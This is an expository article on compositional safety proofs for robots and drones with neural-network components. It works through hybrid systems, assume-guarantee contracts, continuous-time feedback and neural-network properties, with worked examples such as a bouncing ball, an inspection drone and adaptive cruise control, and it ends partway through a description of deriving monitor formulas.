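# Compositional safety contracts for robots and drones with learned components

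## What is the problem, and what do its terms mean?

A compositional safety proof shows that a whole machine is safe by combining separate proofs about its parts. In a robot or drone with learned components, some of those parts are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. The machine's motion can also change abruptly. A drone moves smoothly through the air until its probe touches a wall, when its velocity changes instantly and new forces begin to act. The problem is to find statements about the parts, including the learned ones, that are weak enough to prove but strong enough to prove together that the whole machine is safe.

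In September 2024, researchers in artificial intelligence, robotics and formal methods (the mathematical specification and proof of what systems do) met at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, to discuss reliable robots. The seminar's report, *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods Join Forces for Reliable Autonomy* (Jansen, Kochenderfer and colleagues), says that several research communities had developed ways of controlling complex systems, each for its own setting. Robots are difficult because uncertainty, danger, the tie between software and physics, and the mixture of continuous and discrete behaviour are "present all at once". Often nobody can derive or use equations for the robot's motion, as in manipulation with a lot of contact. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) had observed that theories of compositional design existed for digital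 circuits and embedded systems but not yet for systems with AI in them. Partial theories have appeared since.

### Flow and jump

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and acts on a physical process. Krishna and Trivedi (2015), in *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the modern car as an example. A premium model has 70 to 100 electronic control units, and the airbag's unit must respond within 20 to 30 milliseconds of a severe impact.

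In control engineering, the plant is the physical process being controlled, such as a chemical reactor or the body of a drone. Its state is the list of numbers that, together with the inputs, determines how it will move next. For a drone, these are mainly position, velocity, tilt and rate of rotation. In a closed loop, a controller reads measurements of the state and chooses an input, the plant moves, and new measurements go back to the controller. An error at one moment changes the measurements at the next, so errors can grow or die out. Software usually chooses a new input at fixed intervals and holds it constant in between, while the plant keeps moving.

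A hybrid system is one whose state changes continuously and also jumps or switches mode at discrete moments. Krishna and Trivedi describe such systems with hybrid automata, which are diagrams of modes and the transitions between them. Each mode has a differential equation, called its flow, that governs the state during that mode, and a condition that the state must satisfy for the system to stay in it. Each transition has a guard, which is the condition under which it may occur, and a reset, which sets the state's new value.

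The usual small example is a bouncing ball with height h and upward velocity v. It has a single mode, with the flow dh/dt = v and dv/dt = −g and the condition h ≥ 0. The guard is h = 0 with v ≤ 0, so the transition occurs when the ball is at the floor and not moving up. The reset leaves h unchanged and replaces v with −cv, where c is the fraction of its speed that the ball keeps after each impact.

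A ball that starts at rest at height ℓ lands after t₁ = √(2ℓ/g) seconds. It hits the floor at speed gt₁ and leaves at speed cgt₁, so its next flight lasts 2ct₁, the one after that 2c²t₁, and so on. If c lies between 0 and 1, the ball bounces infinitely many times, but the flight times add up to a finite total, t₁(1 + c)/(1 − c). For a drop of 10 metres with c = 0.5, the total is about 4.3 seconds. Infinitely many jumps in a finite time are known as Zeno behaviour, after the paradoxes of Zeno of Elea.

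No physical ball does this. According to *A model of systems with modes and mode transitions* (2021), a real ball comes to rest after finitely many bounces, as far as anyone can measure, and adding a minimum bounce height removes the infinity from the model. The problem still matters in robotics. *Optimality of Zeno Executions in Hybrid Systems* (2022) notes that Zeno behaviour is to be expected when impacts lose energy, and that models of the same type, with a controlled flow and a fixed guard and reset, are common for walking robots. Zeno behaviour is also a particular problem for safety proofs. An argument that proceeds from each jump to the next covers every bounce of the ball but never gets past 4.3 seconds, so it does not establish where the ball is at five seconds.

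### What a safety proof establishes

Safety means that the state never enters a given set of unsafe states. The usual way to prove this is to find an invariant, which is a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. (A mode invariant is different. It is the condition for remaining in a mode.) *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) mentions the property that the ball never falls through the floor, which means that the states with h ≥ 0 form an invariant. Now suppose the ball must never rise above its starting height ℓ. The states with 0 ≤ h ≤ ℓ do not form an invariant, because they include a ball at height ℓ that is still moving up. Adding the condition v²/2 + gh ≤ gℓ, which limits the energy, makes the set invariant. Flight leaves the energy unchanged and an impact multiplies v² by c², which is less than one, so neither can take the state out of the set.

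The same difference between being harmless now and staying harmless appears in driving. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that has not yet hit an obstacle but is already going too fast to brake in time.

A second way to prove safety uses the reachable set, which contains all states the system can get to from given starting states under given inputs and disturbances. If it contains no unsafe state, the system is safe. In general, the reachable set cannot be computed exactly. Krishna and Trivedi explain that reachability for hybrid automata is undecidable, meaning that no program can always stop with the correct answer. When a neural network controls nonlinear dynamics, computing the exact set for even one time step is generally intractable, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*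 (2026). Verification tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that is certain to contain the true reachable set and is usually larger. A method is sound if it never omits a state that the modelled system could reach.

For the ball that falls from 10 metres, one sound over-approximation is the box of all heights up to 10 metres and all speeds up to 14.1 metres per second. This box includes a ball at 9 metres moving at 10 metres per second, although a real ball moves at no more than about 4.4 metres per second at that height. A tool that uses the box would falsely report that the ball might smash a lamp there. A sound method's only errors are false alarms like this one. Kresse and colleagues stress that a certified controller is safe under the modelled dynamics, but that failure to certify a controller does not mean it is unsafe.

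Guarantees also differ in how long they last. Kresse and colleagues certify a controller for H control steps if the over-approximation of every state visited during those steps, including between decisions, contains no unsafe states. The guarantee extends to unlimited time if, at some step, all the computed next states lie inside the current set, because no new states can appear after that. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the unlimited kind with a car in a crosswind that never leaves the road if the wind shifts by at most 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. A bounded guarantee may be enough for a drone whose battery forces it to land after twenty minutes, provided that the analysis covers the full twenty minutes.

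The crosswind result is a worst-case guarantee, which holds for every behaviour the assumption allows. A statistical guarantee holds with a stated probability or confidence under a sampling assumption, typically that the situations the robot meets in use come from the same distribution as the data behind the guarantee. Lars Lindemann argued for statistical guarantees at Dagstuhl, saying that existing optimization techniques are either too conservative or hard to scale. However, these guarantees depend on the sampling assumption, which a change of season or building can break without any visible fault in the robot.

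### Contracts, and an inspection drone

A safety contract combines an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee that the component gives while the assumption holds. *Pacti* (2023) has the standard formal version, in which a contract is a pair of properties (A, G), and a component implements it if the component satisfies G in combination with every environment that satisfies A. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) writes the same requirement as an implication, A → G. Awkwardly, the contract requires nothing of the component when the assumption fails, so any component satisfies a contract whose assumption can never hold. Composition means deriving a contract for a whole system from the contracts of its parts, and it follows algebraic rules that have their own conditions.

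Some drones fly to a wall and press a sensor against it to check for corrosion. In *Autonomous Aerial Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), a commercial quadrotor held an ultrasound probe against a surface with a force tuned to 2 newtons and measured a wall thickness of 3 ± 0.04 millimetres across three inspections. Magnets held the probe to the surface so strongly that the drone had to pull and twist to get free. A hypothetical version with a learned camera system might have the following contracts, with illustrative figures.

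- Camera network: if the wall is between 0.2 and 5 metres away in daylight, the network's estimate of the distance is within 5 centimetres of the truth.
- Planner: if the distance estimates are that accurate and the drone stays within 10 centimetres of the planned path, each new path avoids all obstacles and approaches the wall at no more than 0.1 metres per second.
- Flight controller: if the path requires only gentle acceleration and the outside forces on the drone total at most 3 newtons, the drone stays within 10 centimetres of the path.
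- Air: if the wind at the site is below 5 metres per second, the air pushes on the drone with at most 3 newtons.
- Contact with the wall: if the probe arrives at no more than 0.1 metres per second, the contact force never exceeds 10 newtons and settles near 2.

Together, these reasonable-sounding sentences prove very little. The contact contract depends on the probe's actual speed, but the planner limits only the planned speed. The flight controller limits the drone's distance from the path, and the drone can still swing quickly back and forth within that distance. The wall may also push with 10 newtons, far more than the flight controller's contract allows for. The planner's contract depends on good tracking and the flight controller's depends on a gentle path, so a careless argument could be circular, with each contract used to justify the other. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through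 Refinement* (Takayama, Iovine and colleagues, 2026) treats this risk as a central question for layered controllers, where a planner works in discrete steps above a controller that acts in continuous time.

The contracts for the air and the wall describe things nobody designed, so they need to be supported by measurements. The camera network's contract is difficult for a different reason, which is that nobody knows how to express a condition like "a wall in daylight" in terms of pixel values. Seshia and colleagues had asked what the specification of an object-recognition module would be, and they proposed specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead. The question was still open at Dagstuhl, where a working group gave two reasons why controllers driven by cameras are hard to verify. Current formal methods work poorly on inputs as large as images, and learning from such inputs is often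 an ill-posed problem because of visual artefacts and because it is hard to model which images will occur. Sydney Katz and colleagues told the seminar that stating properties for large networks matters as much as scaling up the tools that check them.

### Why testing one piece is not enough

Even thorough testing of the camera network on recorded images may not avoid these problems, as research on self-driving cars suggests. In an open-loop test, a network receives recorded scenes and is scored on how closely it matches what an expert driver did. In a closed-loop test, the network steers a simulated car. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) recounts a finding by Dauner and colleagues that open-loop trajectory scores do not predict closed-loop performance, partly because small errors compound. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes the mismatch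 to open-loop tests using situations produced by the expert's driving, while closed-loop tests use situations produced by the network's own driving. Newer open-loop scores that take safety into account do better, but they still rank some systems in the wrong order. For the drone, a poor distance estimate can cause a sharp correction that tilts the camera, so the next image is taken from an angle that the test images never included.

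A proof about the network alone has a related weakness. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out that formally verified properties of a model give practical assurance only when someone connects them to the requirements of the surrounding system.

Test flights of the complete drone include the closed loop, but they can cover only finitely many of the unlimited possible flights. If each flight has a 1% chance of ending in a crash, there is still about a 5% chance that 300 independent flights will include no crashes. Falsification, a deliberate search for failures, is better at exposing faults, but Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, class it among the methods with weaker guarantees than verification, because failing to find a fault doesn't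 prove that none exists. Test results also apply only to the drone as it was flown, so retraining its camera network puts them in doubt.

Daggitt and colleagues state what a proof would need instead. They write the complete system as W(S(N)), a model of the world W around conventional software S around a neural network N, and the safety property as Φ. To prove Φ(W(S(N))), it is enough to find a condition ψ for which two statements hold:

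ψ(N), and for every function f, ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f))).

For the drone, ψ could be the camera contract. The first statement is then that this network's estimates are accurate to within 5 centimetres under the stated conditions, and the second is that the drone is safe with any estimator that accurate. Since the second statement does not mention N, a retrained network needs only a new proof that it satisfies ψ. But ψ must be chosen carefully. Loosening the tolerance to 20 centimetres would make the first statement easier to prove but could make the second false, because the drone might reach the wall before it slowed down.

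## When do contracts compose if time is continuous and states can jump?

Once every part of a robot has its own contract, a proof needs rules for combining them. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) credits Meyer with design by contract, which he proposed for computer programs. A robot's contracts must also account for time, because its physical parts keep moving and influencing each other while the software computes.

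### The algebra of contracts

In the standard algebra, the assumption A and the guarantee G are sets of behaviours, where a behaviour records the values of all variables over time. *Constraint-Behavior Contracts* (Yu, Incer and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) sets out the rules of this algebra, which come from Benveniste et al.

A component has to meet its guarantee G only when the assumption A holds, so it may produce any behaviour that is in G or outside A. Saturating a contract means replacing G with this larger set. This doesn't change which components satisfy the contract or which environments it allows.

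A saturated contract (A₂, G₂) refines another, (A₁, G₁), if it assumes no more and guarantees no less, which means A₁ ⊆ A₂ and G₂ ⊆ G₁. For the inspection drone, a camera contract that guarantees an error of at most 3 centimetres at distances from 0.1 to 6 metres refines one that guarantees at most 5 centimetres from 0.2 to 5 metres. Any camera that satisfies the first contract can therefore be used where the design requires the second.

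The composition of two saturated contracts has

- the joint guarantee: G₁ and G₂;
- the joint assumption: (A₁ and A₂), or not (G₁ and G₂).

The last part of the joint assumption looks odd, but it allows one contract to supply what another assumes. Take the inspection drone's contracts for the air and the flight controller, and suppose that the planned path is gentle. Consider any behaviour with wind below 5 metres per second. If the push is at most 3 newtons, both assumptions hold. If the push is greater, the air's guarantee fails. Either way, the behaviour belongs to the joint assumption, so someone who uses the combined contract has to check the wind but not the push. (The formula also admits some behaviours in stronger wind, but only ones that a correct flight controller never produces.)

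*A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* presents a machine-checked version of this kind of theory. Its authors knew of no earlier formalized proof that such a theory was correct.

### Circular reasoning

The drone's planner and flight controller each relied on the other's guarantee. A simple example of this circularity involves two quantities, x₁ and x₂, that both start at zero. The first contract guarantees that x₁ is always zero if x₂ is always zero, and the second guarantees that x₂ is always zero if x₁ is always zero. Together, the contracts guarantee only that either both quantities are always zero or neither is, so both could still become nonzero.

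In discrete time, the tempting conclusion is correct if each part reacts only to the other's previous value. Both parts are at zero at step 0, so both are at zero at step 1, and so on by induction. Continuous time has no next step, and the conclusion can be false. Take the equations

dx₁/dt = x₂^(1/3), dx₂/dt = x₁^(1/3), with x₁ = x₂ = 0 at time 0.

If x₂ stays at zero, the rate of change of x₁ is zero, so x₁ also stays at zero. The same is true with the roles reversed, so both parts satisfy their contracts. But the equations have another solution, x₁ = x₂ = (2t/3)^(3/2), whose derivative, (2t/3)^(1/2), is the cube root of (2t/3)^(3/2). In this solution, both quantities reach 1 after 1.5 seconds and 8 after 6 seconds. They can also remain at zero for any length of time and then leave together. Both parts still satisfy their contracts, because neither quantity is nonzero while the other is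 zero.

### Weak and strong satisfaction

Saoud, Girard and Fribourg (2021), in *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems*, repair the argument by defining weak and strong satisfaction. A component satisfies its contract weakly if, whenever its inputs have met the assumption up to time t, its state and output have met the guarantee up to time t. It satisfies the contract strongly if the output also continues to meet the guarantee until t + δ, for some δ > 0. Strong satisfaction also requires the output to meet the guarantee at the start. δ can be very short, and it can differ between moments or trajectories.

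Weak satisfaction is enough for contracts to compose when the connections between parts contain no cycles, because the proof can start with the parts that receive nothing from the others and work forward. For systems with cycles, Saoud and colleagues prove that the contracts compose under five conditions.

- Every part satisfies its contract at least weakly.
- The guarantees of the parts that feed into a component imply that component's assumption.
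- Every cycle contains at least one part that satisfies its contract strongly.
- If a part's output meets its guarantee at all times before some instant, it also meets it at that instant.
- If an outside input meets its assumption over some period, it also meets it over every shorter period with the same start.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the guarantees hold only up to some time T before the end. By the fourth condition, they also hold at T itself. Parts that strongly satisfy their contracts then meet their guarantees until slightly after T. Cutting each cycle at one of these parts leaves no cycles, so the weak contracts ensure that all the other parts also meet their guarantees beyond T. This contradicts the assumption.

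The theorem fails without the fourth condition. Saoud and colleagues give the example of a component that copies its input to its output, with a contract that assumes and guarantees that the signal stays strictly between −1 and 1. A continuous signal inside these limits will remain inside for at least a moment longer, so the component satisfies the contract strongly. But if the output is connected to the input, every continuous signal that starts at zero is a solution, including one that grows past 1. The contract doesn't rule this out because the extra time δ shrinks towards zero as the signal approaches the limit. Including −1 and 1 in the permitted range would meet the fourth condition, but the component would no longer satisfy the contract strongly, because a signal at exactly 1 can exceed 1 immediately.

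Engineers can obtain strong satisfaction in several ways, such as sampling the output and holding it constant until the next sample, or delaying it. Saoud and colleagues apply each change to an example with a square root, in which a single component's output feeds back into its own input. Either change removes the unwanted solution t²/4 and leaves zero as the only solution. The drone's planner already works this way if it issues a new path at fixed intervals and leaves it unchanged in between. Its loop with the flight controller then doesn't prevent a proof, although the guarantees must still imply the assumptions.

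A third way is to add slack. If a component's output is continuous and starts within its guarantee, weak satisfaction of the contract implies strong satisfaction of a version whose guarantee is wider by any ε > 0. The neighbours' assumptions must then be wide enough to include this margin, so the method doesn't work for the contracts that require exactly zero.

For many physical systems, none of these changes is necessary. A differential equation is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that changing the state or the input by d changes the rate of motion by at most L times d. The cube root breaks this condition near zero because the ratio of rate to input grows without limit as the input shrinks. The ratio is 100 for an input of 0.001 and 10,000 for an input of 0.000001. Saoud and colleagues prove that weak satisfaction is enough, even with cycles, if the dynamics and outputs are Lipschitz,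 each contract only requires signals to stay within fixed sets, and the input sets are closed and bounded.

In that case, weak satisfaction also has a geometric test. It holds exactly when some closed set K contains all the starting states, lies within the guarantee, and has the property that, at each point on its boundary, every permitted input moves the state inwards or along the boundary. Smooth flight dynamics are usually Lipschitz over a limited range of speeds. Dry friction is not Lipschitz, because the force reverses abruptly when the direction of sliding does. Controllers that switch a motor fully on or off at a threshold are not Lipschitz either.

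### Small gain

Control engineers had an older way to handle loops, the small-gain theorem. Suppose that outside disturbances can push each of two parts to a size of at most 1, and that each part also picks up half the size of the other. Their bounds satisfy

b₁ = 0.5b₂ + 1 and b₂ = 0.5b₁ + 1,

and the solution is b₁ = b₂ = 2. If the gains are 1.2 instead of 0.5, the only solution is −5, which cannot be a size. An assumed bound of 2 leads to a guaranteed bound of 3.4, an assumed bound of 3.4 leads to 5.08, and no finite bound ever supports itself. This does not show that the real system is unstable, because the estimated gains may be too pessimistic. One gain may be greater than 1 if the other compensates, since what matters is whether the product of the gains is less than 1. With gains of 1.2 and 0.5, the bounds are 5.5 and 3.75.

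The circular argument still needs a proof after solving for b, because each bound of 2 depends on the other. Saoud and colleagues provide one by first assuming a slightly larger bound. For one system whose output returns as its input, with gain γ and disturbance bound β, they obtain the bound β/(1 − γ) if γ < 1 and the system starts within that bound. With γ = 0.5 and β = 1, the proof can start from an assumed bound of 2.2. The component then guarantees 2.1, and the difference of 0.1 is the slack that strong satisfaction requires. The same argument works for any smaller positive slack, so the bound is 2.

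*Contract Composition for Dynamical Control Systems* (2022) uses linear programming to check whether local contracts together refine a specification for the whole system. The check took about 30 seconds for a network of 98 components and less than five minutes for one of 198. The paper also simulates one vehicle following another. A single safety proof covered two different controllers because it relied only on their contracts, not their internal structure.

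### What jumps add

When a state jumps, it has two values at the same moment. A ball dropped from 10 metres hits the floor after 1.43 seconds, and its velocity at that time is both downward and upward. Theories of hybrid systems therefore use hybrid time, a pair (t, j) of the elapsed time and the number of jumps so far. The ball is moving down at (1.43, 0) and up at (1.43, 1).

*Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud, 2024) extends weak and strong satisfaction to hybrid time. Connected parts jump at different moments, so their jump counts differ. The paper therefore uses a shared hybrid time that counts the jumps of all the parts. In one example, the first part jumps once at 1 second and twice at 1.5 seconds, and the second part jumps at 0.5 seconds. The shared count rises at each of these four jumps, and a part that is not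 jumping keeps its value.

Strong satisfaction now has two cases when the inputs have met the assumption up to (t, j). If a jump comes next, the output must still meet its guarantee just after the jump. If the system continues to flow, the output must meet its guarantee for some further time δ. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud prove that a strongly satisfied contract remains valid when a system's output is fed back as its input, as long as the guarantee implies the assumption and the guarantee's set includes its boundary. Weak satisfaction is enough for a chain of parts without feedback.

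Contracts need much more slack when states can jump. During smooth motion, any positive slack is enough, because a continuous output takes some time to use it up. A jump can use it up at once, so the slack must be larger than the largest jump in the output. For example, if a flight controller keeps a drone's speed towards a wall below 0.1 metres per second, and hitting the wall can change the velocity by up to 0.15 metres per second, the contracts of the neighbouring parts must tolerate more than 0.25 metres per second. Faster software would not reduce this figure.

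An invariant can remove the need for slack. For every permitted input, a jump from inside the set must land inside it, and flow at the boundary must not lead out of it. If the dynamics also meet certain regularity conditions, including the Lipschitz condition during flow, the guarantee holds under feedback. The theory allows Zeno behaviour, but its guarantees apply only to the hybrid times that a solution reaches, so they end where infinitely many jumps accumulate. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud illustrate their theorems with small examples and leave tools for checking real systems to future work.

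### Values exchanged at intervals

Robots often exchange information only at intervals, so a robot needs to know how far an obstacle could have moved since the last reading of its position. *A Component-based Approach to Hybrid Systems Safety Verification* (Müller, Mitsch and colleagues, 2016) used contracts with fixed ranges, such as a car's speed always being between 0 and a maximum V. Fixed ranges are of little use for avoiding a moving obstacle, because they would require the robot and the obstacle to stay in separate areas.

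Müller, Mitsch and colleagues (2018), in *Tactical Contract Composition for Hybrid System Component Verification*, added two more kinds of contract. A change contract limits the difference between consecutive values, however much time has passed. For example, consecutive speed commands d⁻ and d might satisfy |d − d⁻| ≤ D. A rate contract makes the limit depend on the elapsed time, so an obstacle with maximum speed S satisfies |p − p⁻| ≤ S(t − t⁻). (The same group's 2017 conference paper uses the term "delay contracts" in its title.)

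Each contract is a formula φ → [α]ψ, which means that if φ holds at the start, ψ holds after every possible run of the program α. In each cycle, the program stores the old values, runs the controller, lets the physical process continue for a while and reads new inputs, which can be any values that the assumption permits. The physical process may stop at any moment in the cycle, so the proof also covers the states between readings.

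Their main example has a remote control, a moving obstacle and a robot. At least once every ε seconds, the robot decides whether to follow the remote control's speed command, d. It follows the command only if the obstacle, whose maximum speed is S, is more than (d + S)ε away, and otherwise it stops. If d is 1 metre per second, S is 2 metres per second and ε is 0.1 seconds, the robot needs more than 0.3 metres of clear space to drive. The proof shows that the robot never hits the obstacle while driving, although the obstacle may still run into a stationary robot.

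The composition theorem requires proofs that each component satisfies its own contract and that each output guarantee implies the input assumption at the other end of the connection. The composed system then has all the guarantees and safety properties of its parts. The parts can form a cycle because they exchange values only at the end of each round, which allows a proof by induction over the rounds.

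The second kind of proof can expose a mismatch. If the robot's position sensor has an error of up to Λ, two consecutive readings can differ by up to 2Λ more than the obstacle moved, and the original contracts no longer fit together. Müller and colleagues widen the robot's assumption by 2Λ, which also requires a change to the robot's controller and a new proof.

Müller and colleagues implemented the theorem in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, as a script that builds a complete proof for each new combination of parts. The prover checks every step, so a mistake in the script cannot lead it to accept a false result. In four case studies, they compared this approach with verifying each system as a whole.

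| System | Time by parts | Time as a whole | Manual proof steps (parts / whole) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled robot | 3 minutes | 32 minutes | none / none |
| European train control | about 15 minutes | 255 minutes | none / none |
| Robot avoiding a moving obstacle | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | 31 / 96 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 13 minutes | 9 minutes | 50 / 131 |

Proving the cruise control system in parts took longer than proving it whole, because the system was already small and the contracts added variables for time. The proof in parts still needed fewer than half as many manual steps.

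The method is limited for robots that touch things. In 2016, Müller and colleagues excluded physically entangled components, so the method covers robots that drive on their own but not robots that push each other. In the 2018 version, the components still share no changing variables except the clock, and their differential equations are not coupled between readings. This excludes a drone pressing a probe against a wall, because the force and the motion affect each other continuously.

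### Forces without a direction

A more basic objection is that physical connections have no inputs or outputs. One software component sends a message to another, but a probe and a wall push on each other, and the physics doesn't make either force the cause of the other. An assume-guarantee contract must still specify which variables the component's surroundings control.

Yu and colleagues use a 2-ohm resistor that can withstand at most 8 watts to show what can go wrong. By Ohm's law, the voltage V is twice the current I, so the resistor reaches its power limit at 2 amperes. A contract could assume |I| ≤ 2 and guarantee V = 2I. If a battery fixes the voltage at 2 volts, a real resistor carries 1 ampere. But the contract also permits a current of 10 amperes, because the guarantee no longer applies once the assumption is broken. A contract that stated the assumption in terms of voltage would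 fail in the same way when the surroundings fix the current.

Their alternative, the constraint-behavior contract, consists of a set B of intrinsic behaviours, such as V = 2I, and a set C of constraints within which the component works, such as IV ≤ 8. The rule is to apply B first and then check C. At 2 volts, the current is 1 ampere and the power is 2 watts, which is within the limit. If the behaviour breaks the constraint, the component fails and the contract leaves its behaviour unspecified, apart from the values that the surroundings fix directly.

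These contracts compose by intersection. The joint constraint is the intersection of C₁ and C₂, and the joint behaviour is the intersection of B₁ and B₂. For example, if the first resistor is connected in parallel with a 4-ohm resistor that can withstand 16 watts, and 4 volts are applied, the first carries 2 amperes and the second carries 1. The pair acts as a single 4/3-ohm resistor that can take at most 12 watts, because at that point the first resistor reaches its 8-watt limit.

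Yu and colleagues apply the method to a drone's propulsion system. The motor and propeller share a torque and a rotation speed, and neither has to treat these as inputs. The whole system's requirements are still ordinary assume-guarantee contracts, which require the thrust to be at least the weight at full battery voltage and the drone to be able to hover for a given time. An engineer verifies the design by checking that whenever the system's assumption and all the component equations hold, the component constraints and the system's guarantee also hold.

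This answers the objection about direction but does not make the contracts more expressive. Yu and colleagues prove that each constraint-behavior contract is equivalent to an assume-guarantee contract with the assumption (C or not B) and the guarantee B. The new form mainly makes it easier to write down what a physical part does. It also leaves more work for the final check, which has to cover the solutions of all the component equations together. For the two cube-root equations, the intersection would correctly contain both the solution that stays at zero and the one that grows, but someone would still have to find the one that grows. The drone's propulsion equations avoid this problem because they describe steady operation, but they do not cover the moment when a probe hits a wall.

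### Computing the contracts

The theorems so far apply to existing contracts, and Saoud and colleagues explicitly leave aside where those contracts come from. Monir, Ait Si and colleagues (2025), in *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, compute contracts using a measure called resilience. A part's resilience is the size of the largest disturbance under which it still meets its own requirement. Their method treats each neighbour's influence as a disturbance, even if the neighbour does not tend to cause the worst case.

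For two parts, the algorithm first finds the resilience of part 1 and turns it into a limit on part 2. It then adds this limit to part 2's requirement, finds part 2's resilience and turns that into a limit on part 1. It repeats these steps until neither requirement changes. A small example shows the process. At each step, let the new values be

x₁ ← 0.5x₁ + 0.2x₂ and x₂ ← 0.5x₂ + x₁.

Suppose x₁ starts between −1 and 1 and must stay there, while x₂ starts between −2.5 and 2.5 and must stay between −4 and 4. On its own, x₁ moves to at most 0.5, so part 1 can tolerate a disturbance of 0.5. The disturbance to part 1 is 0.2x₂, so x₂ must stay within 2.5 of 0. Under this requirement, part 2 can tolerate a disturbance of 1.25. The disturbance to part 2 is x₁, which already has to stay within 1, so the algorithm stops. The resulting contracts are that x₁ stays within 1 if x₂ stays within 2.5, and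 that x₂ stays within 2.5 if x₁ stays within 1.25.

Monir and colleagues prove that the contracts are correct if the algorithm terminates, and that the requirements never become looser as it runs. They also extend the method to larger networks, where weights divide each part's tolerance among its neighbours. The requirements can include reaching a target by a deadline as well as staying safe, whereas earlier methods for computing contracts mostly dealt with safety. Their nonlinear case study is a direct-current microgrid, a small local power network.

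The method works in discrete time and over a finite number of steps, so it proves nothing about what happens between steps or after the last one. The correctness theorem also assumes that the algorithm terminates. The algorithm finds the largest possible assumptions only among sets that allow the same disturbance in every direction. If a drone can tolerate a sideways push of 3 newtons but a downward push of only 1, the computed contract would allow 1 newton in both directions. Useful contracts might therefore exist even if the method finds none, because assumptions with a different shape might work. The method also needs a function that gives each part's next state from its current one.

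## How can a neural network be given a contract that a proof can use?

Computing a contract for a component requires a mathematical description of it. A neural network's weights describe it exactly, but a proof can do very little with them. Mitsch notes in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that copying a network into a formal model typically makes it infeasible to analyse the system over unlimited time. The proof needs a short statement about the network to use in place of the weights. Daggitt and colleagues use a property ψ for this in their two-part proof. One part shows that the network has ψ, and the other shows that the system is safe with any function that has ψ.

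### A car in a crosswind

Their crosswind car moves in discrete steps. At each step, its sideways position changes by its own sideways velocity plus the wind speed. As before, the wind shifts by at most 1 per step and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The network receives the new reading x₀ and the previous reading x₁, and the car adds the network's output to its velocity. The property ψ is

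if |x₀| ≤ 3.25 and |x₁| ≤ 3.25, then |N(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25.

In other words, the output must be within 1.25 of x₁ − 2x₀. If the car has drifted from a reading of 1 to 2, the ideal correction is −3, and anything between −4.25 and −1.75 is acceptable.

A little algebra explains these numbers. Suppose that the car was at position p₁ and is now at p₀. Without a correction or a change in the wind, it would move as far in the next step as it did in the last one and arrive at 2p₀ − p₁. A correction of exactly p₁ − 2p₀ would return it to the centre of the road. Three things can spoil this correction:

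- errors in the two sensor readings, which contribute at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75;
- the network's deviation from the ideal correction, which is less than 1.25;
- the next shift in the wind, which is at most 1.

These add up to less than 3, so the car ends the step less than 3 units from the centre. Its next sensor reading is then within 3.25, and ψ applies again. By induction, a car that starts at rest in the middle of the road in still air never leaves the road, which extends 3 units to each side of the centre.

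The proof uses nothing about the network except ψ. It assumes a limit on how fast the wind changes but not on the wind speed, because the model lets the car's sideways velocity grow as large as necessary to cancel the wind, which no real car could do. The proof covers only the car's positions at the end of each step, because Daggitt and colleagues chose a discrete model for simplicity.

They used a language called Vehicle to carry out the proof in four theorem provers (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra). The user writes ψ once, and Vehicle translates it into a training objective for the network, a set of queries for a network verifier and a definition for the theorem prover. The network verifier, Marabou, is a program that checks whether a statement about a network holds for every input in a given range. Writing ψ only once matters because a proof about the network and a proof about the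 system can't be combined if they rely on slightly different properties.

### Deriving the property from a safety proof

Someone had to work out the crosswind property by hand. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, instead derive such a property from an existing safety proof. Their method, VerSAILLE, uses differential dynamic logic, the logic of the KeYmaera X prover, which Müller and colleagues used to prove their robot contracts. Programs in this logic can contain differential equations, free choices and loops that repeat any number of times.

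The running example is adaptive cruise control, where a car follows another that drives at a constant speed. Let p be the gap between the cars, v the speed at which the gap is closing, and a the following car's acceleration, which lies between −B and A. The controller decides at least once every T seconds.

The method starts with a control envelope, a rule that gives all the actions proved safe in each state. Here, the envelope always allows full braking. It allows another acceleration a if the car could still stop closing the gap in time after T seconds of it:

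p − Tv − T²a/2 > (v + Ta)²/(2B).

The left side is the gap after T seconds, and the right side is the distance that full braking would then require. A further condition rules out a collision partway through the interval. Teuber and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that a car that starts with enough room to brake and follows the envelope never hits the car in front, however long the trip. The proof's invariant is that the current braking distance, v²/(2B), fits within the gap.

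They set T to 0.1 and both A and B to 100. Suppose the gap is 10 and the closing speed is 40. The braking distance is 8, so the car is still safe. If it kept its speed for another 0.1 seconds, the gap would shrink to 6 while the braking distance stayed at 8, so the envelope forbids keeping that speed. Solving the inequality shows that the car must brake at about 47 or harder.

The next step uses ModelPlex, which turns an envelope into a monitor formula. The original purpose of this formula was to let software check a controller's actions while the controller was running. The formula contains only arithmetic and logical connectives, with no loops or differential equations. It relates the current state to a proposed action and is true only if the envelope allows that action.

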